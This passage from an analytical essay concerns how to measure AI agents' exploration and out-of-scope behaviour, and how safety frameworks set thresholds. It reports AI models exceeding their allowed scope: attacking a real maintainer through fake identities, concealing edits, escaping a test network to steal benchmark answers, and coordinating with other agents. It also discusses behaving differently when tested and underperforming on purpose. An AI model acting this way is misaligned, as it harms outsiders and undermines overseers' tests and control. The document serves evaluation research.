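The forbidden tool is also easy to use, because its description appears in the agent's instructions and it needs no inputs. This is a sensible way to isolate a choice, but the agent no longer has to find and judge options, which are steps where skill could affect exploration. When agents had to locate the extra information themselves, as in *PrivacyPeek*, more capable ones tended to collect more information they didn't need. The two results are compatible, because *PropensityBench* holds constant much of the skill that *PrivacyPeek* lets vary.

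Noticing still seems to matter a little. When the researchers gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name, o4-mini's rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the instructions still named the tool and warned of the consequences of using it. Renaming a file from "credentials" to "notes" could likewise change the results a lot.

### A design that would measure exploring

These benchmarks score transfers, overrides, suppressed messages and calls to forbidden tools, so they don't measure exploration directly. Agents read many files along the way, but this reading isn't scored. An evaluator could extend the comparisons between useful and useless shortcuts, and between permitted and forbidden ones, to reading by crossing them in a single experiment.

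In the backup task, the script could fail because the server's address has changed. The first folder listing shows another team's file of server notes. In the useful version, the script's log shows that the address changed and that the new one is in the notes. In the useless version, the log also includes the new address, so reading the notes can't improve the repair. The prompt includes the sentence "You may read the other team's notes" in half of the trials and "You may not read the other team's notes" in the rest. The two sentences draw equal attention to the file.

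The agent also needs a slower permitted way to find the address, such as a diagnostic program. Without one, the useful and forbidden version would repeat the blocked variant of *Instrumental Choices*. The evaluator uses the record of the agent's commands to score whether it opened the notes. In a separate batch, the evaluator tells the agent to open the notes and use them, to check that it can.

The table gives some invented results, as percentages of trials in which the agent opened the notes.

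| Useful, permitted | Useless, permitted | Useful, forbidden | Useless, forbidden | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 2 | 1 | The agent explores to get the task done and treats the boundary as a rule |
| 80 | 20 | 50 | 6 | It explores to get the task done and weighs the boundary against the gain |
| 80 | 78 | 3 | 3 | It looks whether or not looking helps, but stays within its limits |
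| 80 | 78 | 79 | 77 | It reads whatever is there, or it overlooked the sentence about the notes |
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 1 | It seldom explores, and the separate batch shows whether it could |

The second row shows why odds are a better measure than percentage points. Forbidding access lowers the rate by 30 points when the notes are useful and by 14 when they aren't, which makes the rule look more effective in the useful version. But the rule cuts the odds roughly fourfold in both versions, so the agent gives it about the same weight in each.

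How differently the agent treats useful and useless notes depends partly on skill, because it has to judge whether reading them will help. In the third row, the agent may read out of habit or something like curiosity, or it may be unable to tell that the notes are useless. Running another batch and telling the agent in the prompt that the notes contain nothing new would separate these explanations, because an agent that still opened them would not be misjudging their value.

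The difference between how often an agent reads permitted and forbidden notes is closer to a pure measure of disposition, provided the agent has noticed the rule. If equally skilled agents differ widely on this measure, exploring outside scope is mainly a matter of disposition. If newer models improve only at telling useful notes from useless ones, the improvement is in capability.

Existing experiments each cover part of this table. Engländer and colleagues planted answers that were useful and not forbidden. PrivacyPeek's extra files were unnecessary and outside the task's scope, though often no rule mentioned them. These tests used different agents and tasks, so their rates can't be compared directly. A crossed experiment would also need several tasks, because three tasks produced most of the shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*.

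### When the agent suspects a test

All of these designs assume that an agent behaves in a test as it would in real use. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched their transcripts for signs of evaluation awareness and found 11 clear cases in 1,680 runs, or 0.65%. They warn that the search can't detect unexpressed awareness. Järviniemi and colleagues found much higher rates in the Claude 4.5 models, which makes those models' results harder to interpret.

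Searching transcripts may also become less reliable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening in the models it tests before release. Those monitors often read the agent's written reasoning, which is also where evaluators have to look for evaluation awareness. Frequent suspicion would also leave evaluators with few runs to compare. If a model suspected a test in 90% of 210 runs, for example, only 21 runs would show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. However, a model can suspect a test without acting differently.

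Anthropic's stricter measure counts a transcript only if the model's internal activity connects its suspicion of being tested to a choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's automated audit transcripts met that standard, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The post argues that Anthropic has said little about the size, or even the direction, of the effect on behaviour. It calls the missing property evaluation invariance, meaning that a model behaves the same whether or not it believes someone is testing it.

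Evaluators can measure invariance by changing what the model believes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a test with a tempting shortcut, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line cut the odds of taking the shortcut almost sevenfold for the newer model and hardly changed them for the older one. The study took a few days and used a single environment, and its author calls it tentative. The line may also have worked as a hint to behave well. Even so, an effect of that size could easily hide the difference between permitted and forbidden notes.

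Suspicion can also make behaviour worse, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may decide that nothing it does there matters. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

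An agent that explores more will find more clues that it is being tested. In the AISI sandbox study, the agent concluded from what it found that it was being evaluated. If agents become more careful after such a discovery, the most exploratory ones will hold back the most, and a test will underestimate their drive. Evaluators should record whether an agent mentions a test and when it first does so. The timing helps distinguish suspicion that may have influenced the agent's decision whether to open the notes from suspicion that may have come from reading them.

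## Security tests in which one run shows both ability and tendency

In the backup task, an engineer can say which files are off limits and count how often the agent reads them anyway. Security tests seldom allow such a clear count, because finding things nobody pointed out is part of the skill being measured. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for example, evaluators hide a piece of data, the flag, in a simulated network called a cyber range and tell the agent to retrieve it. The agent has to map the network, read whatever it can reach and try any login it finds, so opening Dana's credentials file there would be part of doing the task well.

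If graders record only whether the agent got the flag, the agent loses only time by searching more widely. On Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' response curves, such a task has no upper limit on readiness to explore. To learn what a skilled attacker could do with the model, evaluators also order it to break in and often switch off the developer's filters, which removes much of what might hold it back. If the agent then goes beyond the simulated network, that single run shows that it can do so and that it does so under those conditions.

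### The AI Security Institute's incident of July 2026

The clearest example comes from a comparison of two cyber ranges at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

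On 28 July 2026, the institute's security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Staff ended all runs within an hour, then reviewed the transcripts. In 10 of the 122 runs, they found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 searched the internet for terms related to its challenge and found a public software project, which it seems to have mistaken for part of the test. It tried to get malicious code into the project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. When someone objected in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. The activity lasted about a day and a half, according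 to a timeline from the institute's technical report described by the software developer Willison (2026).

In that run, the agent had been asked to explore the range, so mapping it was within scope. It is less clear whether the web search was, because the agent had internet access for its task and nobody had told it what not to look up. The attempt to plant code in a stranger's project was plainly outside scope, but it was no longer exploration. AISI adds that agents often explore a sandbox to learn what they can access, and that none of these agents tried to break out of theirs.

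### What the run rates can support

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 acted outside the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs. The tenth out-of-scope run was GPT-5.6 Sol's. The table's last column gives the 95% confidence interval that would apply if the runs were independent.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
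|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models combined | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same true rate, a gap at least this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The five other models took no unsanctioned actions, but they averaged about nine runs each. A model with the same rate as Mythos 5 would take no unsanctioned actions in nine runs about 12% of the time, so these results are weak evidence about any one of the five.

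The runs were not independent, however. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and material. Later agents found and used these. Suppose, for illustration, that five of the nine out-of-scope Mythos 5 runs went out of scope only because of such leftovers. Without those five, the model's rate would be 4 in 38, or 10.5%, and chance alone would produce a gap that large between it and GPT-5.6 Sol more than a third of the time.

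The later runs are still some evidence, because an agent had to come across the leftovers, recognise their use and act on them. Many agents in the experiments by Engländer and colleagues failed to do this with planted answers. But the later runs show how readily an agent joins an unsanctioned plan, which may differ from how often it would start one. Counting actions instead of runs would make the problem worse, because most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one agent.

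### Persistence, faulty tasks and missing rules

AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to persistence. The agent had a difficult goal and kept searching for ways to reach it, and some of those it found involved deceiving people. On this account, the trait that caused the incident also makes an agent good at cyber ranges. An evaluator who rewards persistence inside the range can't then treat it as an unrelated fault when it leads the agent outside.

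The institute had also misconfigured the prompt in a number of runs, so the agent wrongly believed that no solution existed within the intended scope. Like the blocked variant in the tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, those runs show what an agent does when it thinks it has no permitted way to succeed. If one model received the faulty prompt more often than another, the error would also distort the comparison between them.

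In some runs, the agent behaved this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended, so faulty prompts don't explain every case. These runs are stronger evidence of a disposition, but they aren't conclusive, because the agent may have lacked the skill to follow the permitted route. To rule that out, an evaluator would have to show that the same model could complete the task by the intended route when told to use no other.

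The institute also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or avoid social engineering, because this had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training. Järviniemi and colleagues later tested, in a simulation, how much difference information and instructions would have made. They condensed Mythos 5's transcript, up to just before it submitted the malicious code, into a summary from which the model could resume. Then they added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

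With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every one of 25 runs. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. Only adding the order reduced the number of attacks, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause. The order appeared in a summary of the agent's own earlier work, where it may carry less weight than it would in a user's instructions. That makes the three remaining attacks somewhat less alarming.

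Willison considered the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and disabled filters. This set-up explains how the attacks were possible, and it probably raised the rate for every model. It explains the difference between models less well, because all seven had internet access and one of them still produced most of the incidents.

### Incidents behind a closed network and in ordinary work

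On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed the other large incident of that month, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped a test environment whose network was supposed to be closed. They were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, and OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse such work. The models reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took the benchmark's solutions from its database.

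This run is much stronger evidence of capability than a high score would have been. OpenAI concluded that skills its models had shown in simulated networks also apply to real systems. The models' benchmark score became worthless, however, because they had obtained the answers. An evaluator who discarded the run as cheating would lose the best evidence of what the models could do.

The evidence about exploring is more mixed. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution, which suggests that they searched as a means to an end. But they also used exposed login details to enter four accounts on other services. They used two as a relay and as storage, but only read the other two and didn't use them to get into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping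 out what it could do.

Reading two accounts and then leaving them alone looks like over-acquisition, but the agent may have had a practical reason, since it couldn't know whether an account would be useful until it looked inside. The value of information depends on what an agent expects to find, so finding nothing useful doesn't prove that it was exploring for its own sake.

To estimate a tendency from incidents like this, evaluators need a count of comparable runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard that count is to choose. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. A rate of four in 481 million greatly underestimates the tendency, because in most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to gain such access. Only 9.2 million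 contained enough signs of internet access for a second review, and many of those will have involved no hacking task.

The four incidents are also difficult to classify. All of them happened in security tests where the agent was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. An agent that believes what it was told will treat every system it finds as part of the exercise. Its attack on a real company may then show that it is skilled and failed to question its instructions, without showing that it was willing to go outside the test's scope.

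Less severe cases can be more informative about tendencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier hacking incidents. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

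Two of the four kinds involve getting information from behind a restriction, which would count as success in a hacking test. When someone asks an agent for ordinary research, getting past a paywall isn't part of the skill they want, so it is easier to attribute to a disposition. But a weaker model might stop at the paywall only because it couldn't find a way past.

### Similar searching, different endings

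To find out how common such attacks are, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security challenges. Each named an in-scope target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers tracked how far each of eight models went towards attacking an outsider, from investigating a third party to trying to deliver malicious code. They also used the models' written reasoning to classify why runs stopped short.

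| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

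In these challenges, all eight models often investigated a third party, but they varied widely in how readily they acted on what they found. An evaluator who recorded only whether an agent investigated third parties would therefore see much less difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 than the table shows.

The two models at the bottom of the table have attack rates of zero for different reasons. A zero is reassuring about a model's tendencies only if the model could have attacked. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged an attack to be out of scope or harmful, which reflects its disposition. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it saw practical obstacles, so a more skilled model with the same disposition might have attacked. The researchers suggest that this may partly explain why attack rates rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

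Some of the other rates are uncertain too. Opus 4.8 reached its text limit in 153 of 200 runs, so it might have attacked more often with a higher limit. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it may have acted differently than it would on the real internet. The reasons for stopping are also only a rough guide, because many transcripts contained more than one.

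### The fall from 39% to 3.1%

An Anthropic test bears more directly on whether ability and tendency can diverge. It places models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and records whether they use credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

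If using outside credentials depended only on skill, a stronger model should do it at least as often as a weaker one. Mythos 5.2 is the stronger model, and it did so less than a tenth as often. The earlier formula for finding a file applies here as well:

P(uses outside material) = P(tries) × P(succeeds, if it tries)

Escaping a weakened sandbox takes little skill, so both models probably had a high chance of succeeding if they tried. The chance that they would try must then have fallen by a factor of about 12, which is good evidence that developers can change the tendency without reducing the ability.

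The rival explanation is that Mythos 5.2 suspected a test. It voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, UK AISI reported that a pre-release version considered the possibility of an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in one of the institute's own tests. A simple calculation shows how much suspicion could explain. Let q be the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test, and k the fraction of its usual rate that remains when it does. If its underlying tendency had not changed since Mythos 5, and Mythos 5 itself suspected almost nothing, then

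observed rate = 39% × (1 − q + qk)

If suspicion stopped the behaviour completely (k = 0), the model would have to suspect a test in 92% of scenarios to bring the rate down to 3.1%. That is below the 96% from the institute's test, so suspicion could in principle account for the whole fall. But suspicion may only reduce the behaviour. In peralice's test, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut about a fifth as often as usual when told that it was in a benchmark, which gives a k of about 0.2. With that value, the observed rate could not fall below 8% even if the model suspected a test every time. This k comes from a different model and test, so this is only a rough argument that something besides suspicion changed.

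Opus 5.5 used outside material at almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2, although suspicion appeared less often in its output. If suspicion mainly determined that rate, Opus 5.5 should have used outside material more. The comparison isn't decisive, however, because a model's suspicion doesn't always appear in its output.

The same doubt applies to the simulated challenges. The rate of attempted attacks fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, but Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models mentioned one much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the drop to better alignment.

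Even if a model holds back because it suspects a test, it has kept the ability and is choosing not to use it, so its tendency has still changed separately from its ability. But it is unclear which disposition the developer has produced. The model may leave outside credentials alone in general, or only when it thinks someone is checking. Both dispositions would produce the same sandbox figures but very different behavior in deployment.

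The newer model may also be better at working out what is in scope. That gain in skill would lower the rate, as when an agent recognises that a folder belongs to Dana. Evaluators could test for this by asking both models, in separate runs, which files the task permits. If Mythos 5 answered as well as Mythos 5.2 but still used out-of-scope files, better understanding would not explain the difference.

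### How to record such a run

An evaluator can make several entries for each run and note which question each one helps to answer, because a single verdict such as "solved" or "cheated" leaves out most of the information in these runs. The last column shows such entries for the institute's most serious run.

| Entry | What it is evidence for | In the most serious AISI run |
|---|---|---|
| Furthest result by any route | Capability | Prepared malicious code and put it before a real maintainer, who refused it |
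| First step beyond the task | Disposition to explore | Searched the web for related projects, which nobody had forbidden |
| First effect on outsiders | Disposition to act without permission | Tried to change a stranger's software project |
| Access, filters and rules | How far both results apply elsewhere | Open internet, filters off, no rule about outsiders |
| State of the intended route | Whether the agent had a permitted alternative | To be checked for each run, since some prompts were faulty |
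| Links with other runs | How much weight the run has in a rate | Left a message for later agents |
| Stated beliefs about the setting | Whether the agent misjudged the scope | Called the people it targeted "personas" |

Separating the second and third entries keeps an evaluator from treating an attack as a very strong form of curiosity. All eight models in the simulated challenges often investigated outsiders, but two never tried to deliver an attack, so investigation and attack need separate rates. The evaluator would calculate the investigation rate over every run in which an agent had the means to look beyond the task, and the attack rate over only the runs in which it found something it could have acted on.

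A run that breaks the rules should still count in full towards the capability result, with a separate score for the intended task. To measure the tendency, evaluators should treat linked runs as one group, or start each run in an environment that contains nothing left by earlier agents. They should also report runs with faulty prompts separately, since those runs measure how an agent responds when a route appears blocked.

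With new safeguards, evaluators will need to record one more outcome, "stopped", for runs that a monitor cuts short. AISI (2026) holds that evaluation environments must prevent harm however the models behave, and the institute is introducing monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that ends a task when a model aggressively probes its test environment. A stopped run still shows that the agent tried, but it gives only a lower limit on what the agent could have done, so the evaluator should never record it as "failed".

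## What each classification does to thresholds

Developers use thresholds to decide whether a model's exploration score calls for more safeguards, and they define most of these thresholds by capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers and lists capability thresholds first among the elements they share. Skill at exploring can therefore help push a model over a threshold, but often no threshold covers a habit of exploring unasked.

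### Where exploring falls in four frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in December. Its "capability or usage" thresholds cover help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks and doesn't mention exploration by agents.

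Even the threshold for misaligned systems doesn't depend on disposition. It applies to systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". These systems must plausibly be able to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely if something directs them towards that goal, so a model can meet the threshold without any inclination to sabotage. Skill at exploring would count towards its capacity for autonomous operation.

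Propensity matters only after a model has met the threshold. Anthropic pledges to describe its systems' capabilities and propensities in regular risk reports. It also recommends that developers argue strongly that their systems won't commit such sabotage, which may include evidence that the models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users. Unrequested exploration could be part of that evidence, but it would not make a model meet the threshold.

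Parts of the policy take typical behaviour into account. The automated research threshold can be met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. An observed doubling would reflect how models work in everyday use, including how readily they look things up. Anthropic must also publish a separate risk analysis if it publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than those already analysed, or if a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. A model with the same skills as its predecessor but a worse disposition could meet the second condition without meeting the first.

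Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) doesn't mention agents exploring either. It tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, but OpenAI still applied it to a new model, Astra, in September.

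Skill at exploring would fall under cybersecurity. A model can reach the High level by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. One way to reach the Critical level is to devise and carry out new attack strategies "given only a high level desired goal". An agent given only a goal must decide for itself to map the network, so readiness to explore is part of the capability at this level. An evaluator could probably still add "explore thoroughly" to the prompt, but a step-by-step reconnaissance plan would be more help than the threshold allows.

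OpenAI also lists research categories, which it studies but does not yet track with thresholds. One is the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction, sufficient for something like a cyberattack. Two others, distorting evaluation results and undermining safeguards, combine "ability and propensity." If a model has High or Critical capability in a tracked category, its safeguards must withstand any tendency to undermine them that OpenAI has discovered. An agent that searched its sandbox for weaknesses and used them would fit that description, but one that read Dana's credentials and stopped there probably would not.

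Exploring is unlikely to get its own threshold under this framework. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the resulting risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and reading files doesn't cause that by itself. Unrequested exploring could instead come under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers investigating and disclosing unexpected or concerning behaviour. OpenAI published it in September 2026 with six reports of such behaviour.

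Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is also organised around levels of capability. A model that reaches one of its Critical Capability Levels may pose severe risks. In April 2026, version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger assessment and mitigation earlier. The misuse levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, while misalignment shares a section with machine-learning research. Version 3.0 lists agency and tool use among the capabilities that evaluators need to assess across all these risks. Skill at exploring fits both, and unrequested exploring might count as a sign of agency.

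The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice treats dispositions most explicitly, listing propensities separately from capabilities. Neither list names exploring, though it could fall under either. But the entries are sources of risk for developers to consider, so an agent can show a listed propensity without crossing any level. OpenAI (2026) explained in May how its practices align with the code and with Californian law, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. A developer in that position could assess unrequested exploring as a propensity under the code but have no threshold for it in its own framework.

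### One model under both classifications

In a hypothetical attack exercise, a model tries to reach a protected server in a practice network. It succeeds in 15 of 100 runs when the evaluator states only the goal, and in 70 of 100 when the evaluator also tells it to explore. The developer's policy requires further safeguards once the success rate reaches 50%.

If exploring is a capability, the relevant score is 70%. With 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 60–78%, so even the low end is above the 50% mark, which OpenAI would call an indicative threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, would consider the score alongside other evidence and could ask for more tests. If the committee found High capability in cybersecurity, OpenAI would require tighter security, safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against misalignment before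 large-scale internal use.

If exploring is a disposition, the relevant score is 15%, with an interval of about 9–23%. A committee that saw only this score could conclude that the model had not reached the threshold and recommend no further action. OpenAI's rules should prevent that mistake, because they require evaluations to approximate the full capability that an attacker could extract, using the highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI also treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound.

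Now suppose the developer trains the model to explore less. Its success rate falls to 2% without the instruction to explore but remains 70% with the instruction.

| | Exploring as a capability | Exploring as a disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Goal plus "explore thoroughly" | Goal only |
| Score before training | 70% | 15% |
| Score after training | 70% | 2% |
| Result against the 50% threshold | Over it both times | Under it both times |
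| What could change the score | Losing or gaining skill | Also a new prompt, scaffold or round of training |

After training, the model rarely explores, but it still can, so the safeguards are still required under the capability classification. Under the disposition classification, the developer can report a large improvement, even though an attacker could undo it by adding two words to the prompt.

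The lower scores don't keep the model under the threshold if an attacker can retry. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 15% of the time has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. At a 2% success rate, it takes 35 attempts for the chance to pass 50%, which may still require very little effort from an attacker. A percentage threshold therefore also has to specify the number of attempts, or two evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

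### What a disposition threshold would have to measure

The 15% figure measures how well the model attacks when it is told to attack but not told to explore. It isn't a good measure of what the model would do unasked, because the model was told to attack in all 200 runs. To find out whether it would break into systems without being told to, the evaluator would have to give it ordinary work and count how often it tried.

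A limit of 50% would make no sense for such a test. The amount of harm depends on how much work the model does:

expected break-ins = tasks × share with an opening × P(tries) × P(succeeds, if it tries)

Suppose a company gives the model 100,000 maintenance tasks a month, and a vulnerable outside system is within reach in 1% of them. If the model tries to break in during 0.5% of those tasks and succeeds in 70% of its attempts, the company can expect 3.5 break-ins a month. This assumes that the model explores as thoroughly when it has decided to break in as when someone has told it to explore.

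Reducing the tendency by a factor of ten would reduce the expected number of break-ins to 0.35 a month, or about one every three months, whereas halving the success rate would only halve the original number. For this threat, training that makes the behaviour rarer lowers the risk, but the developer would get no credit for it under the capability classification.

Verifying that a model stays below a low limit takes many runs. To be 95% confident that a model tries to break in on fewer than 0.1% of occasions, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs without an attempt. Each run must present a real opportunity, and the model must behave as it would outside a test. By contrast, 100 runs were enough to show that the invented model was over the capability threshold. An evaluator could also put the model under pressure to see how bad the tendency can get, but could not use the result as an everyday rate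 in the formula.

### The case for capability alone

A model's classification under a threshold needs to stay stable from week to week, and dispositions change too easily for that. In the tests by Qu and colleagues, how often a model went out of scope depended heavily on its scaffold and, in some scenarios, on whether its instructions stated the scope. A disposition score therefore applies to a model with particular instructions and a particular scaffold, and many users choose their own. OpenAI reassesses a model when its deployment changes enough to outdate the existing reports, for example when users gain access to fine-tuning. Under a disposition threshold, a new set of standing instructions could require another test.

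Training can also bring a disposition back. Ye and colleagues increased unprompted exploration by rewarding models for exploring. Anyone with a model's weights could try something similar, so OpenAI's framework suggests that evaluators fine-tune a model before testing it if the company plans to release the weights. A developer who placed such a model below a threshold because it rarely explored would be relying on every later user not to change it.

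Keeping restraint out of the capability score also prevents a developer from counting a model's reluctance to explore twice, first when deciding whether the model is dangerous and again as a safeguard. In its framework, OpenAI describes rerunning capability evaluations on a model with its safeguards in place as a "flawed approach" to showing that they work, and it now assesses each safeguard separately. By the same reasoning, the 70% should determine whether the model needs safeguards, and the training that reduced 15% to 2% should be assessed as a possible safeguard.

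A capability threshold is harder to satisfy by training for the test than a disposition threshold is. A developer under pressure to release a model could train it to behave well in situations that resemble evaluations, and models that recognise evaluations may do this without anyone intending it. A model can also manipulate capability scores by deliberately underperforming. But elicitation can sometimes reveal a hidden skill, while no number of well-behaved runs proves that a model will behave well when it believes nobody is checking.

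### The case for adding dispositions

These arguments are strongest when the threat is a malicious user, who can supply whatever inclination the model lacks. They are weaker when nobody intends harm, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without being asked to. How often such incidents happen depends both on how skilled models are and on what they tend to do when a goal is hard to reach.

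Capability thresholds also stop distinguishing between models once all the strongest ones have crossed them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the Critical cybersecurity threshold, which means that "with the right tools and access" it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Critical is the framework's highest level. Two models that meet it could still differ in behaviour as much as Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 did in Anthropic's weakened sandbox. A real difference of that size would matter to anyone running the models, but a cybersecurity threshold would put them in the same category.

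Thresholds also affect what developers work on. If only capability counts, making a model less likely to snoop never moves it back under a threshold, so the threshold gives the developer no reason to do that work. The developer may still do it for other reasons, such as keeping customers or satisfying a later safety review.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it collected some of that evidence in smaller runs. This requirement works like a disposition threshold, since a model's behaviour helps determine whether training continues. However, the announcement doesn't specify which behaviours count or what rate would be acceptable, so an outsider couldn't tell whether a model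 that often explores outside scope would pass.

### Letting capability decide which models to test

The two positions are compatible if a model's capability determines whether its disposition must be tested. Anthropic's policy worked this way before its 2026 rewrite. Once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research, the company had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. OpenAI's new monitoring of training also depends on capability. It looks for unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards, which are behaviours, but OpenAI requires it only for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, during training and evaluations that use tools.

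This arrangement fails if the developer misjudges capability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. A capability test that missed a model's skill at exploring would lead to the same mistake, because the low score would also exempt the model from a test of its tendencies.

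Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold also gets harder as models approach it. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, because it had promised one for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This lower bar makes mistakes about the threshold less serious, since a model just under the threshold still gets the assessment.

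A low threshold may not be enough where progress is uneven. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* identifies a narrower gap in that framework, where only the cybersecurity thresholds trigger safeguards against misalignment. A model with High capability in biology that habitually read files outside its scope would face safeguards against misuse, but its biology score alone would not require safeguards against its own behaviour.

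Access is a useful second trigger for testing how a model explores. Many models far below any dangerous capability level can open a colleague's readable file, and whether this causes harm depends largely on what the file contains and what else the agent can reach. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems already takes access into account. A developer could extend the idea by measuring unrequested exploring in every model that will work with real credentials or private records, whatever its capability score. The invented model would then need safeguards against attackers because of its 70% score, and a separate test on ordinary work before anyone gave it a login.

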